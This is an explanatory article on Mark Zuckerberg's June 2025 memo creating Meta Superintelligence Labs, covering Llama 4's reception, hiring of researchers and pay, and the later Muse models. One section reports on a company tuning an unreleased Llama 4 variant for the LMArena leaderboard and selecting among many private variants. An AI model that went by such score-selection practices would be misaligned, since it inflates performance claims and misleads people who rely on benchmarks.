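# Mark Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo founding Meta Superintelligence Labs

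## What the memo says and what led to it

On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sent employees a memo about artificial intelligence. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and moved Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Alexandr Wang, until then the head of the data company Scale AI, would lead it, with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, as partner. The memo is about 700 words long, and more than a quarter of it is a list of new recruits.

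The memo leaked at once, and Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025) carried Bloomberg's report the same day. Goldman's *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (2025) quoted several passages that evening. Shibu's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025) notes that CNBC released the whole text, and Fortune printed it on 2 July from a copy Goldman had obtained.

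Superintelligence has no agreed formal definition. Goldman described the usual sense as an intelligence that vastly exceeds human abilities in virtually every domain, and set it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of work. Zuckerberg gave the staff no definition, and reporters supplied their own. Bloomberg Law wrote of systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans", a definition that a human-level system would meet. Fortune wrote of AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. A month later, Zuckerberg gave investors a far stricter definition in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), describing AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Most of these definitions describe AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, but they differ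 enough that the same model could meet one and fall far short of another.

In the memo, "the frontier" means the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, is the long-term research group that the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus founded at Meta in 2013. By 2025, a separate generative AI group ran Llama, the family of models that accounted for most of Meta's reputation in the field.

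### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. The 2023 and 2024 versions did well, but Fortune (2025) reported in June that people in the field regarded Llama 4, released in April 2025, as a flop. They complained of a rushed release, a lack of transparency and possibly inflated performance figures.

The dispute over figures centred on one leaderboard, LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, credited an "experimental chat version" of a Llama 4 model called Maverick with a score of 1417. People who compared this version with the Maverick that Meta had released found that the two behaved differently.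 On 8 April LMArena's operators said in a statement, copied by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked model to please human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for inspection and said they would add the public version to the ranking.

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could come near the top, that the released model ranked lower because it lacked this tuning, and that many benchmarks of this kind were easy to game (excerpted in Willison, 2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called the allegations of cheating "simply not true", according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

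At the end of the month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena had privately tested 27 Meta models in a single month before the launch of Llama 4. The site let a few large developers submit many variants and publish only the score they liked best. This inflates results even when the variants are equally good, because each score contains random error from the votes and the developer can pick the highest. With 27 equally good variants and independent, normally distributed errors, the top score would on average be about two standard errors above the models' true strength. The count shows that Meta had the opportunity to select a score this way, but not how much of the 1417 came from selection and how much from tuning. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

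LeCun gave the harshest account in a January 2026 *Financial Times* interview, which The Decoder summarised. He said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was by then leaving Meta to start a company and had long been sceptical of large language models, so he is hardly a neutral source. But Zuckerberg and LMArena agree with him that a special leaderboard version existed. The claim that the manipulation went further rests on LeCun's word, and Al-Dahle disputes it.

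Meanwhile, Meta kept delaying Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It had previewed the model in April as one of the world's smartest while it was still in training. Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had first planned to release Behemoth at a developer event that month, then postponed it to June and again to "fall or later" because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. These were internal dates, and Meta had never publicly committed to one. Citing the same report, Nusca (2025) wrote in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress.

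Meta also had no reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one. In a 2026 interview with Big Technology, a Meta executive admitted that the company had fallen behind on reasoning and on "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network runs for any given input. The executive said this "pretty public disappointment" led Zuckerberg to see AI as the foundation of the whole company rather than one bet among many. LeCun said more bluntly that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the generative AI organisation.

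### Wang, Scale AI and the failed acquisitions

In April, soon after the Llama 4 launch, Zuckerberg began asking people outside Meta for advice. One of them was Wang, who was in a staff meeting when a WhatsApp message arrived asking for a call. Zuckerberg and Wang told the story in October 2026 in *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint*. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts that the call lasted about 44 minutes, as Zuckerberg remembers it, and that two days later Wang sent a long private document on what Wang would do in Zuckerberg's position.

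As Zuckerberg remembered it, Wang told him in April that a leading lab does not need many people but does need high "talent density", the share of a team who are exceptionally good. Wang also advised him to be ready to start again from nothing. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the path Llama 4 had put Meta on and was prepared to rebuild the team, so he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave other labs.

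Only these two men have described the document publicly, and they did so eighteen months later, on the day Meta launched a new model. They had good reason to tell a tidy story. But the memo supports their account of at least the first principle, because in it Zuckerberg described the new lab as a "small talent-dense effort".

Wang had started Scale AI with Lucy Guo in 2016, when he was 19, and dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company sold human labour for training AI. Its workers first drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photographs to help self-driving cars learn to recognise them, and later helped refine language models' training data and test the models' performance. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that Scale claimed to serve every leading large language model, including Meta's and its rivals'.

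Meta announced its deal with Scale on 12 June. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, which valued Scale at a little over $29 billion. Wang moved to Meta with a small group of colleagues but kept a seat on Scale's board. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) described the payment as cash and the stake as non-voting. Meta therefore did not gain formal control of Scale, and its most visible gain was Wang. O'Brien described the deal as part of a pattern in which Microsoft had hired the leaders of the start-up Inflection AI, Google those of Character.AI and Amazon those of Adept, all without formally acquiring the companies. Wang told the podcaster David Senra that the negotiation took five or six weeks from the first call, according to the Chinese translation of the interview in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026).

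Scale was no longer a neutral supplier once Meta owned half of it. This made it an awkward partner for Google and OpenAI, which had been customers. The analyst Benedict Evans (2025) expected most of Scale's clients to leave.

Zuckerberg had tried to buy other companies too. Before investing in Scale, Meta discussed a takeover of Perplexity, an AI search start-up that investors had recently valued at $14 billion. The two sides could not agree, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Discussed Buying Perplexity Before Investing in Scale* (2025), and Meta also tried to hire Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product but was valued at $32 billion. It turned down a takeover offer from Meta earlier in 2025, and Sutskever reportedly declined to join Meta himself, according to Globes' *Ilya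 Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer*, which cited American press reports. Sutskever's statement of 3 July, on the website of SSI (2025), acknowledged rumours of companies looking to buy the firm but did not name any. It said that the team was "flattered by their attention" but would carry on with its work.

Less is public about the third target, Thinking Machines Lab. Evans listed it among the companies that Meta had reportedly discussed buying, with a valuation of $10 billion. Evans added that all these deals together would have cost a smaller share of Meta than the 10% of Facebook that Zuckerberg paid for WhatsApp.

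### The text

Zuckerberg opened the memo by linking superintelligence to the accelerating pace of AI progress. He then predicted "a new era for humanity", promised to do what it takes for Meta to lead, and described the goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone".

The memo says superintelligence is "coming into sight" but gives no evidence for this, such as a benchmark result, a forecast or an account of what had changed. Zuckerberg gave a reason on the July call with investors, when he said Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. On the same call, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025), he put superintelligence years rather than quarters away. "Coming into sight" could therefore mean several years away, which staff could not have learned from the memo.

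Zuckerberg doesn't define personal superintelligence in the memo either, though he uses the phrase "personal superintelligence for everyone" twice. He explained the idea in a public essay on 30 July. Wang told Senra that he, Friedman and others had helped Zuckerberg write a document on personal superintelligence in the summer of 2025, but his description could fit either the memo or the essay.

The memo then places all of Meta's "foundations, product, and FAIR teams" in MSL, together with a new lab that would develop the next generation of models. The foundations teams were those that worked on Llama. Research, model building and products now all reported to Wang, Meta's first chief AI officer, whom Zuckerberg called "the most impressive founder of his generation". Goldman pointed to the risk that Meta's many AI scientists, some of whom had already left, might not welcome a leader who was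 not a computer scientist. The memo mentions neither LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, nor Al-Dahle, whose organisation had built Llama 4.

Friedman was to oversee AI products and applied research. He had run GitHub under Microsoft's ownership, then become a prominent AI investor, and had sat on an advisory group at Meta for a year. Goldman reported that he was also a long-standing investor in Scale and had co-hosted a security summit for it in Utah in November 2023, which the memo doesn't mention. He and Wang, the two leaders of MSL, already knew each other well. The memo is less clear about how they would divide authority. Zuckerberg first wrote that Wang would lead MSL, then that Friedman would "partner with Alex" to lead it, with the details of Friedman's role still to be settled.

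The memo then lists eleven recruits, researchers and engineers mostly from OpenAI, with a line on the models or systems each had worked on. Zuckerberg goes on to say that work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 will continue while the new lab starts research aimed at reaching the frontier "in the next year or so". This is the only deadline in the memo, and the closest he comes to admitting that Meta is not yet at the frontier. He does not mention Llama 4's reception, the leaderboard dispute or Behemoth.

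Zuckerberg closed by calling Meta "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world" and gave four reasons: money for computing power, experience with products for billions of people, a lead in AI glasses, and a company structure that permits bold decisions.

The memo does not mention safety, the risks of superintelligence, or alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The omission alone is weak evidence of Meta's position on safety, since a staff announcement about reporting lines is not a safety policy. But the memo also discusses the future of humanity and the market for wearable devices, and a reader who took its first two sentences literally might expect at least a line on what could go wrong. The memo also leaves out open source, which is more surprising in a message to Meta's own staff, because free release had been what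 most distinguished Llama from its main American competitors. Employees could not tell from the text whether the next generation of models would be open.

Zuckerberg compares Meta with its rivals in competitive terms, though he never uses the word "race", which recurs in the press coverage. He writes that Meta can build more computing power than "smaller labs", has "deeper experience" with products, and can act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness".

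## The memo's case that Meta could reach the frontier

Zuckerberg's closing argument in the memo amounts to a three-step business plan. Meta's business income pays for computing power, a small team of experts uses it to train a leading model, and Meta's apps and glasses deliver the model to billions of people. The four advantages he listed mostly support the first and third steps. For the second step, the support he gave in the text that Fortune printed was optimism about "this new influx of talent" and about developing two lines of models in parallel.

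Meta had just done poorly at that middle step with Llama 4, even though it already had the income, the users, the glasses and the same founder in charge. Those advantages could help a good team, but they had not been enough for the team that built Llama 4.

### Money for computing power

Zuckerberg claimed that Meta could build "significantly more compute than smaller labs", meaning more computing power. Fortune put Meta's planned spending for 2025 at $64 billion to $72 billion, against $28 billion of capital spending in 2023. The final figure for 2025 was $72.2 billion, according to Witman. In January 2026, the bottom of Meta's forecast range for the year was $115 billion. Meta has raised that figure at every quarterly report since (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). By October the range was $135 billion to $145 billion, about five times the 2023 level.

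Spending on this scale helps to explain how Meta could start again so quickly. It trained its latest large model, Muse Wonder, at its own Prometheus data centre, which Meta's launch announcement describes as "gigawatt-scale". But the comparison with "smaller labs" favours Meta because it covers OpenAI and Anthropic and leaves out Google, which is not smaller than Meta and also has a huge advertising business to pay for its models. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites an estimate by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that technology companies would spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, nearly twice the 2025 total. Meta accounts for less than a fifth of the $790 billion.

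Small labs can also rent computing power that larger companies build. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of nine tests. Meta ranked below both companies, although it had more money than either.

The income is also under more strain than it was when Zuckerberg wrote the memo. Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026, but Gerut reports capital spending of $34.9 billion that quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year before. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Meta also took a $10 billion charge that quarter for a legal settlement over teenagers' safety, so AI may not account for the whole fall. To keep funding AI, Meta said it would create a new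 class of stock and shift investment away from Reality Labs, its loss-making division that develops virtual reality and the AI glasses. Unless the savings come only from headsets, Meta will be cutting investment in the glasses, the third of its advantages, to help fund the first.

### Products and glasses

Meta's experience with mass products could help it distribute a model, but it is less clear how that experience would help build one. The memo says the Meta AI assistant has more than a billion monthly users. Meta can offer them new features without having to attract them first.

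Meta's data may also help it reach the frontier. When Collison asked on Cheeky Pint whether Meta's store of images and video gave it an advantage in training models that handle both images and text, Zuckerberg called it "very helpful". Wang put more weight on choosing to focus on the problem. Zuckerberg also argued that personal products need models with a particular mix of skills, which is a reason for Meta to train its own. His example was martial arts coaching. Cameras in his gym film him, and Meta's Muse agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, picks out still frames and comments on his balance during the one-minute break between rounds.

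Meta launched the Muse agent as an app in the United States on 8 September 2026. It soon became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to figures Witman cites from the research firm Sensor Tower. That is a strong start for a new app, but it is 0.25% of the audience Zuckerberg claimed for Meta AI, and downloads do not show how many people kept using it.

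Cost is the harder obstacle to giving everyone a frontier model, and the memo doesn't mention it. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) put the average cost of running Muse Wonder at $6.95 per task in the index. These tasks are long and difficult, and an ordinary question would cost far less, but a company that wants to serve billions of people still has good reason to use a cheaper model. Meta said it would release Muse Wonder first to paying subscribers of the Muse app, and later use it to develop specialised models for everyone.

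Muse Ember, which Meta released on 9 November, fits this need better. It costs $0.14 per task, about a fiftieth as much as Muse Wonder, and scores 36 against Muse Wonder's 44. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 also scores 36 but costs $0.41. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) places Ember on the "efficiency frontier", meaning that no model scores higher for less money. This is an achievement and useful to a company with Meta's audience, but the frontier in the memo meant having the most capable models.

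The claim about glasses concerns only the last step of the plan. In *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025), Forrester analyst Mike Proulx observes that Zuckerberg, on the July 2025 call with investors, picked out glasses rather than Meta's apps as "the main way" superintelligence would enter people's daily lives. If Zuckerberg is right, a lead in glasses would matter a great deal, but it would not make the model more intelligent. So far, the Muse agent has reached users mainly as a phone app.

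### Founder control

In the memo, Zuckerberg argued that Meta's structure made it bolder than its rivals, but he did not name the feature he had in mind. He most likely meant his own voting power. His shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote him.

His account of the spending decision in late 2025 shows how this works. "We haven't seen the models yet", he recalled on Cheeky Pint, and Meta was about to commit "$100 billion, $200 billion". The figure was an offhand estimate, but it is the right order of magnitude. At an executive gathering in Hawaii around that time, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly took Wang aside. According to Wang in Witman, Li warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" and that the model had to work. Even if Wang made the warning stronger in hindsight, a chief executive who needed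 shareholders' consent would have struggled to commit so much without a model to show them.

The same control also removes a check on bad bets. Witman notes that Zuckerberg earlier put tens of billions of dollars into a "metaverse", a set of virtual worlds that few people wanted to spend time in. Investors who disagree can sell their shares, and executives such as Li can warn him, but he makes the final decision. The memo mentions only the benefits of this control, as one would expect of a message meant to rally staff.

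### Two tracks and a deadline

The memo described two lines of work. Llama 4.1 and 4.2 would keep improving Meta AI and the agents that Meta used internally. Only the new lab, later called TBD Lab, was meant to reach the frontier and had a deadline for doing so.

Running both tracks made sense as a hedge. Wang had advised Zuckerberg in April to be ready to start from nothing, but Meta's assistant had a billion users, and the company could not stop improving it while a new team started over. But the tracks competed for the same people. Zuckerberg told staff in the same passage that he would ask several of them to move to the new lab, and anyone able to choose between the two could see that he cared more about the new lab.

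| Date | What happened | Part of the memo it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Wang divides MSL into four groups | One organisation for all AI work |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs in MSL | More people joining "at all levels" |
| November 2025 | LeCun leaves to found a company | FAIR's place inside MSL |
| January 2026 | Llama 4 is still the newest Llama | Llama 4.1 and 4.2 |
| 8 April 2026 | MSL releases Muse Spark, its first model | Research on the next generation |
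| 8 September 2026 | Meta launches the Muse agent app | Products that reach billions |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta launches Muse Wonder, the first MSL model it calls frontier-class | The frontier "in the next year or so" |

Meta does not appear to have released Llama 4.1 or 4.2, the models in the memo's first track. They were meant to power Meta AI, but Muse Spark, from the second track, took that role within ten months.

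Wang also reorganised MSL seven weeks after the memo, dividing it into teams for research, training, products and infrastructure. Goldman reports that some executives were expected to leave as a result and that at least one team was closed. In an email to staff that Business Insider published, Wang admitted that reorganisations are disruptive but promised "more velocity over the long term". Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven recruits listed in the memo, became chief scientist.

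The October job cuts affected roughly a fifth of an organisation of about 3,000 people. They fit Wang's belief that a leading lab needs few people, although in the memo Zuckerberg had applied that idea only to the new lab. LeCun left the next month to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. His departure may have made MSL easier to run, but it also left fewer senior people at Meta to argue that large language models were the wrong approach.

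Taken literally, "the next year or so" ran to about the middle of 2026. Muse Spark arrived nine months after the memo and Muse Wonder after fifteen and a half. In its October announcement, Meta dated the "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months earlier, in August 2025, which makes the work look a little faster. According to Lichtenberg, Wang later said that Meta had chosen to delay the launch of its Muse model for months, so the technical work may have been finished closer to the deadline than the release dates suggest. "Or so" can stretch to cover fifteen months, but whether Muse Wonder is at the frontier is harder to settle.

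### How close the Muse models came

Muse Spark was already a clear recovery from Llama 4. It ranked in the top five on Artificial Analysis' benchmarks at release and gave Meta the reasoning model it had lacked. In July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced "major gains" in coding and in using computers and other software tools.

Muse Wonder came in two versions. The stronger, Muse Wonder Full, is available only to subscribers of Meta's coding product, Muse Code, while developers can pay to build on the weaker one. Both are closed, unlike Llama. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index at launch, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On that evidence, Meta had reached the frontier or come close enough that the difference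 hardly mattered.

Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, with harder tests of coding and science and with 60% of the score coming from private test sets or held-out answers. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 58, and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50 if Artificial Analysis ran it on the whole index. The standard Muse Wonder scored 44, 14 points behind Opus 5.5 and two behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to release its weights.

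The older index probably made Meta look closer to the leader than it was, because it bunched the best models together. The best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader on that index but twelve points behind on the new one, so a two-point deficit on the old index was weaker evidence of parity than it looked.

The figures alone do not establish that Meta again tuned a model to public tests, a suspicion raised by the dispute over Llama 4's leaderboard score. Muse Wonder may have lost ground because the new index covers more of what it is bad at. Half of the index is coding and science, whereas Meta built the model mainly for personal and professional agents, and Full came first on GDP.pdf, one of the three tests of knowledge work.

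To address the suspicion of narrow tuning, Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks like those it had targeted in the last stage of training and on tasks it had not targeted. Given its score on the targeted tasks, Full did better on the untargeted ones than the earlier model's results would predict. Meta credits Full's larger base model, which is the model before that last stage of training. The result is some evidence against narrow tuning, but Meta compared only its own models, so the comparison doesn't show how either would do against a rival's on unfamiliar tasks.

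Meta's position looks weaker still when price is considered. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the new index at $1.27 per task, 11 points more than Muse Wonder for less than a fifth of the cost. By late 2026 Meta was competitive in small, cheap models and ahead on at least one test of professional work, but its best general models were some way behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. It is fair to describe Meta as near the frontier, but whether it was at the frontier depends on which version of the index one prefers, and the newer one is the better test.

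### What investors made of it

In August 2025 the main doubt was whether Meta could build a competitive model. Meta's shares fell more than 2% on the day of the reorganisation news, then recovered most of the loss. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told Goldman that rivals' models kept improving while Llama had "seemingly stalled", and he expected the new team to need time to settle in. His forecast was reasonable, since the first model was still eight months away. Newman still liked Meta's prospects, because it could use AI to attract more daily users and sell more advertising without leading in research. Proulx thought Meta was lagging but wasn't worried by the constant reorganisation, which he considered normal in such a fast-moving field.

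By October 2026 the argument had shifted to whether the models would repay their cost. Otto wrote before the third-quarter results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns for shareholders. Meta reported the results nine days after launching Muse Wonder. Gerut reports that the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, as investors focused on revenue growth and the popularity of Meta's new AI tools. By the next morning they were down 3%, which Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, attributes to the size of the spending commitment. Neither movement clearly shows what investors thought of Muse Wonder, because a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case a few hours before the results.

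## The recruitment of researchers

Zuckerberg offered the eleven recruits named in the memo as evidence that Meta's next attempt would go better than Llama 4. He had done much of the recruiting himself. He told staff that he had spent "the past few months" meeting people inside Meta, at other labs and at start-ups. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that he drew up a wish list, and also reports that he visited candidates at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup. According to Outlook Business, he also invited candidates to his estate at Lake Tahoe and made "exploding offers", which expire within days and leave a candidate's employer little time to respond.

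Recruits could also expect to join a small team, in line with Wang's April advice on talent density, and to have a lot of computing power. The new team, TBD Lab, worked near Zuckerberg's office, according to The American Bazaar. Outlook Business reported that from 2026 recruits would be able to use Prometheus, the Ohio data centre where Meta later trained Muse Wonder. Researchers at a large lab compete with their colleagues for chips, so a bigger share per person may have attracted some recruits as much as the salary did.

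### The eleven recruits

| Recruit | Came from | Work the memo credits |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; the o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini; multimodal post-training |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation; earlier image models at Google |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5; image generation |
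| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o; four o-series models; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3; led work on synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pre-training for Gemini; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini; earlier perception models for Waymo's self-driving cars |
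| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference, the running of trained models; earlier 11 years at Meta |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI start-up | Technical lead for the voice assistant Maya; earlier a senior engineer at Google |

Eight of the eleven had helped OpenAI and Google build reasoning models, which Meta lacked. Zuckerberg wrote that Bansal "pioneered RL on chain of thought". Reinforcement learning (RL) here means rewarding a model during training when its chain of intermediate steps ends in a right answer, so that it learns to favour such steps.

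Six had worked on images, speech or machine perception, which are useful skills for a company whose apps are full of photographs and video and whose glasses have a camera. Three had worked on post-training, in which developers use examples and feedback to shape a model's behaviour. Only Rae's entry mentions pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data. The balance suggests that Zuckerberg thought Meta was weakest in the later stages, although almost any group of strong researchers from OpenAI would have had experience with reasoning, since the leading labs were working on it in 2025.

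Hiring continued after this list. Wagner (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, that by late July more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had both worked on reasoning at OpenAI, were among the later arrivals. Ruoming Pang, Apple's top executive for AI models, left for Meta a week after the memo, according to Gurman (2025) in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree*. The American Bazaar put the summer's total at more than 50 specialists.

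### What Meta offered

None of the recruits' contracts is public, so the best-known pay figures come from rivals, unnamed sources and the press. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the first in June 2025, when he said that Meta was offering many OpenAI researchers "$100 million signing bonuses" and "more than that" in compensation, as Shibu reports. The second amount was annual pay, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). With the bonus, such an offer would be worth more than $200 million in its first year.

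Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" and that the market was hot but "not that hot". Meta came closest to confirming a figure in a statement that 凤凰网 attributes to Meta spokesman Andy Stone, in a document from an internal meeting, that a small number of leadership roles would receive $100 million in total compensation. Fortune (2025) wrote in August that some recruits had reportedly received offers above $100 million, typically spread over several years. Over four years, $100 million comes to $25 million a year, about an eighth of the first-year sum that Altman's version implies. Both men had an audience to manage, since Altman was trying to keep his researchers and Bosworth was speaking to employees who had mostly not received such offers.

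Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctorate at the University of Washington and co-founded the start-up Vercept, reportedly received a larger offer. Press reports, including one in the *New York Times*, put it at $250 million. Other outlets said it would run over four years, an average of about $62 million a year. He had reportedly turned down half that amount before Zuckerberg met him in person. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) put the reported upper limit for new hires at $300 million over four years. Bloomberg reported that Pang's package was worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

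The largest and most disputed figure concerns Andrew Tulloch. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered him up to $1.5 billion over six years. Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta, then worked at OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Gizmodo explains that the total depended on bonuses and on how well Meta's shares performed. Stone called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down. He joined Meta that October on terms that neither side disclosed, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. TNW's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) later gave $1.5 billion as his reported package, although the only public evidence for that number concerns the offer he refused.

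Even high estimates of the recruits' pay are small compared with Meta's spending on computing power. Paying 50 recruits $300 million each over four years, which is almost certainly an overestimate, would cost $15 billion, or $3.75 billion a year. That is about 5% of Meta's capital spending in 2025. If the recruits helped Meta get 5% more out of its data centres, they would roughly pay for themselves. This helps explain why Zuckerberg could make such offers without being reckless, and why smaller companies could not easily match them.

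### How rivals responded

Altman had said that Meta's offers were failing to win over his staff. On 27 June Meta signed four of OpenAI's researchers, Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune carried. Nusca and Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, concluded that Altman was "at least partially" wrong. On 30 June Zuckerberg named seven people from OpenAI in the memo.

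Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, compared the loss of researchers to "someone breaking into our home". OpenAI promised its researchers that it would fight to keep them and said it was "recalibrating" pay, so Meta's offers probably also raised the incomes of people who stayed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's head of human resources called Meta's tactics "desperate" and "unethical".

Altman also argued that Meta "had to go quite far down their list". Zhao is a better counterexample than the later hires from Thinking Machines Lab, who TNW thinks contradict Altman. Wagner notes that Zhao co-authored the original ChatGPT paper and was one of just over 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The Thinking Machines hires came from another company, and mostly after Altman had spoken, so they are weak evidence of whom Meta got from OpenAI in June. Altman may still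 have been right that others turned Meta down first, but only someone with Zuckerberg's list could check.

Google DeepMind enforced contract clauses that barred departing researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months while it kept paying their full salaries, according to TNW. AI models can fall behind within months, so a year's delay makes a recruit much less valuable.

### Who left and who arrived

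The first researchers left within weeks. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI after less than a month, The Decoder reported, and Rishabh Agarwal announced in late August 2025 that he was leaving. He praised Meta's "talent and compute density" but wrote that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". Meta's spokesman Dave Arnold said that only Knight had belonged to TBD Lab and that the others worked in the wider organisation. The Decoder dismissed this as hair-splitting, but the distinction matters a little, because Zuckerberg's promise of a small elite team applied only to the new lab. None of the three was on the memo's list, and Agarwal had joined Meta in April, before the lab existed.

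The *Financial Times* reported that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork, and that Meta then gave him the title of chief scientist. According to The Decoder, the report was based on four people familiar with the matter. Zuckerberg had described Zhao's role differently when he announced the appointment in July, writing that Zhao had "co-founded the new lab" and been its lead scientist "from day one". Stone repeated that Zhao had been a leader from the start.

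The Decoder points out that the two accounts are compatible, because a founding scientist can also threaten to quit. Other evidence suggests that Zhao's position was not settled at the outset. Zuckerberg's memo listed him without a title, last in alphabetical order, and Wagner reported that Meta had spent months looking for a chief scientist. Either a threat or Zuckerberg's stated reason, that recruiting had gone well enough to make the role official, would explain the timing of the promotion.

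By the time Meta hired Tulloch in October, it had wound down its recruiting spree "from its headiest days", Hagey and Bobrowsky (2025) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal*. His hiring was part of a longer pursuit of Thinking Machines Lab. After Murati refused to sell the company, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of her employees, according to a *Journal* report relayed by Reuters. By April 2026 Meta had hired five of the lab's founding team, TNW reported, including Joshua Gross, who had built Tinker, the lab's main product.

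TNW adds that Meta was willing to pay more for the individuals than the roughly $1 billion it had reportedly offered for all of Thinking Machines Lab. The comparison depends on the disputed $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch. The takeover figure is also doubtful, because investors valued the company at $12 billion in July 2025 and Murati would have had little reason to consider a twelfth of that.

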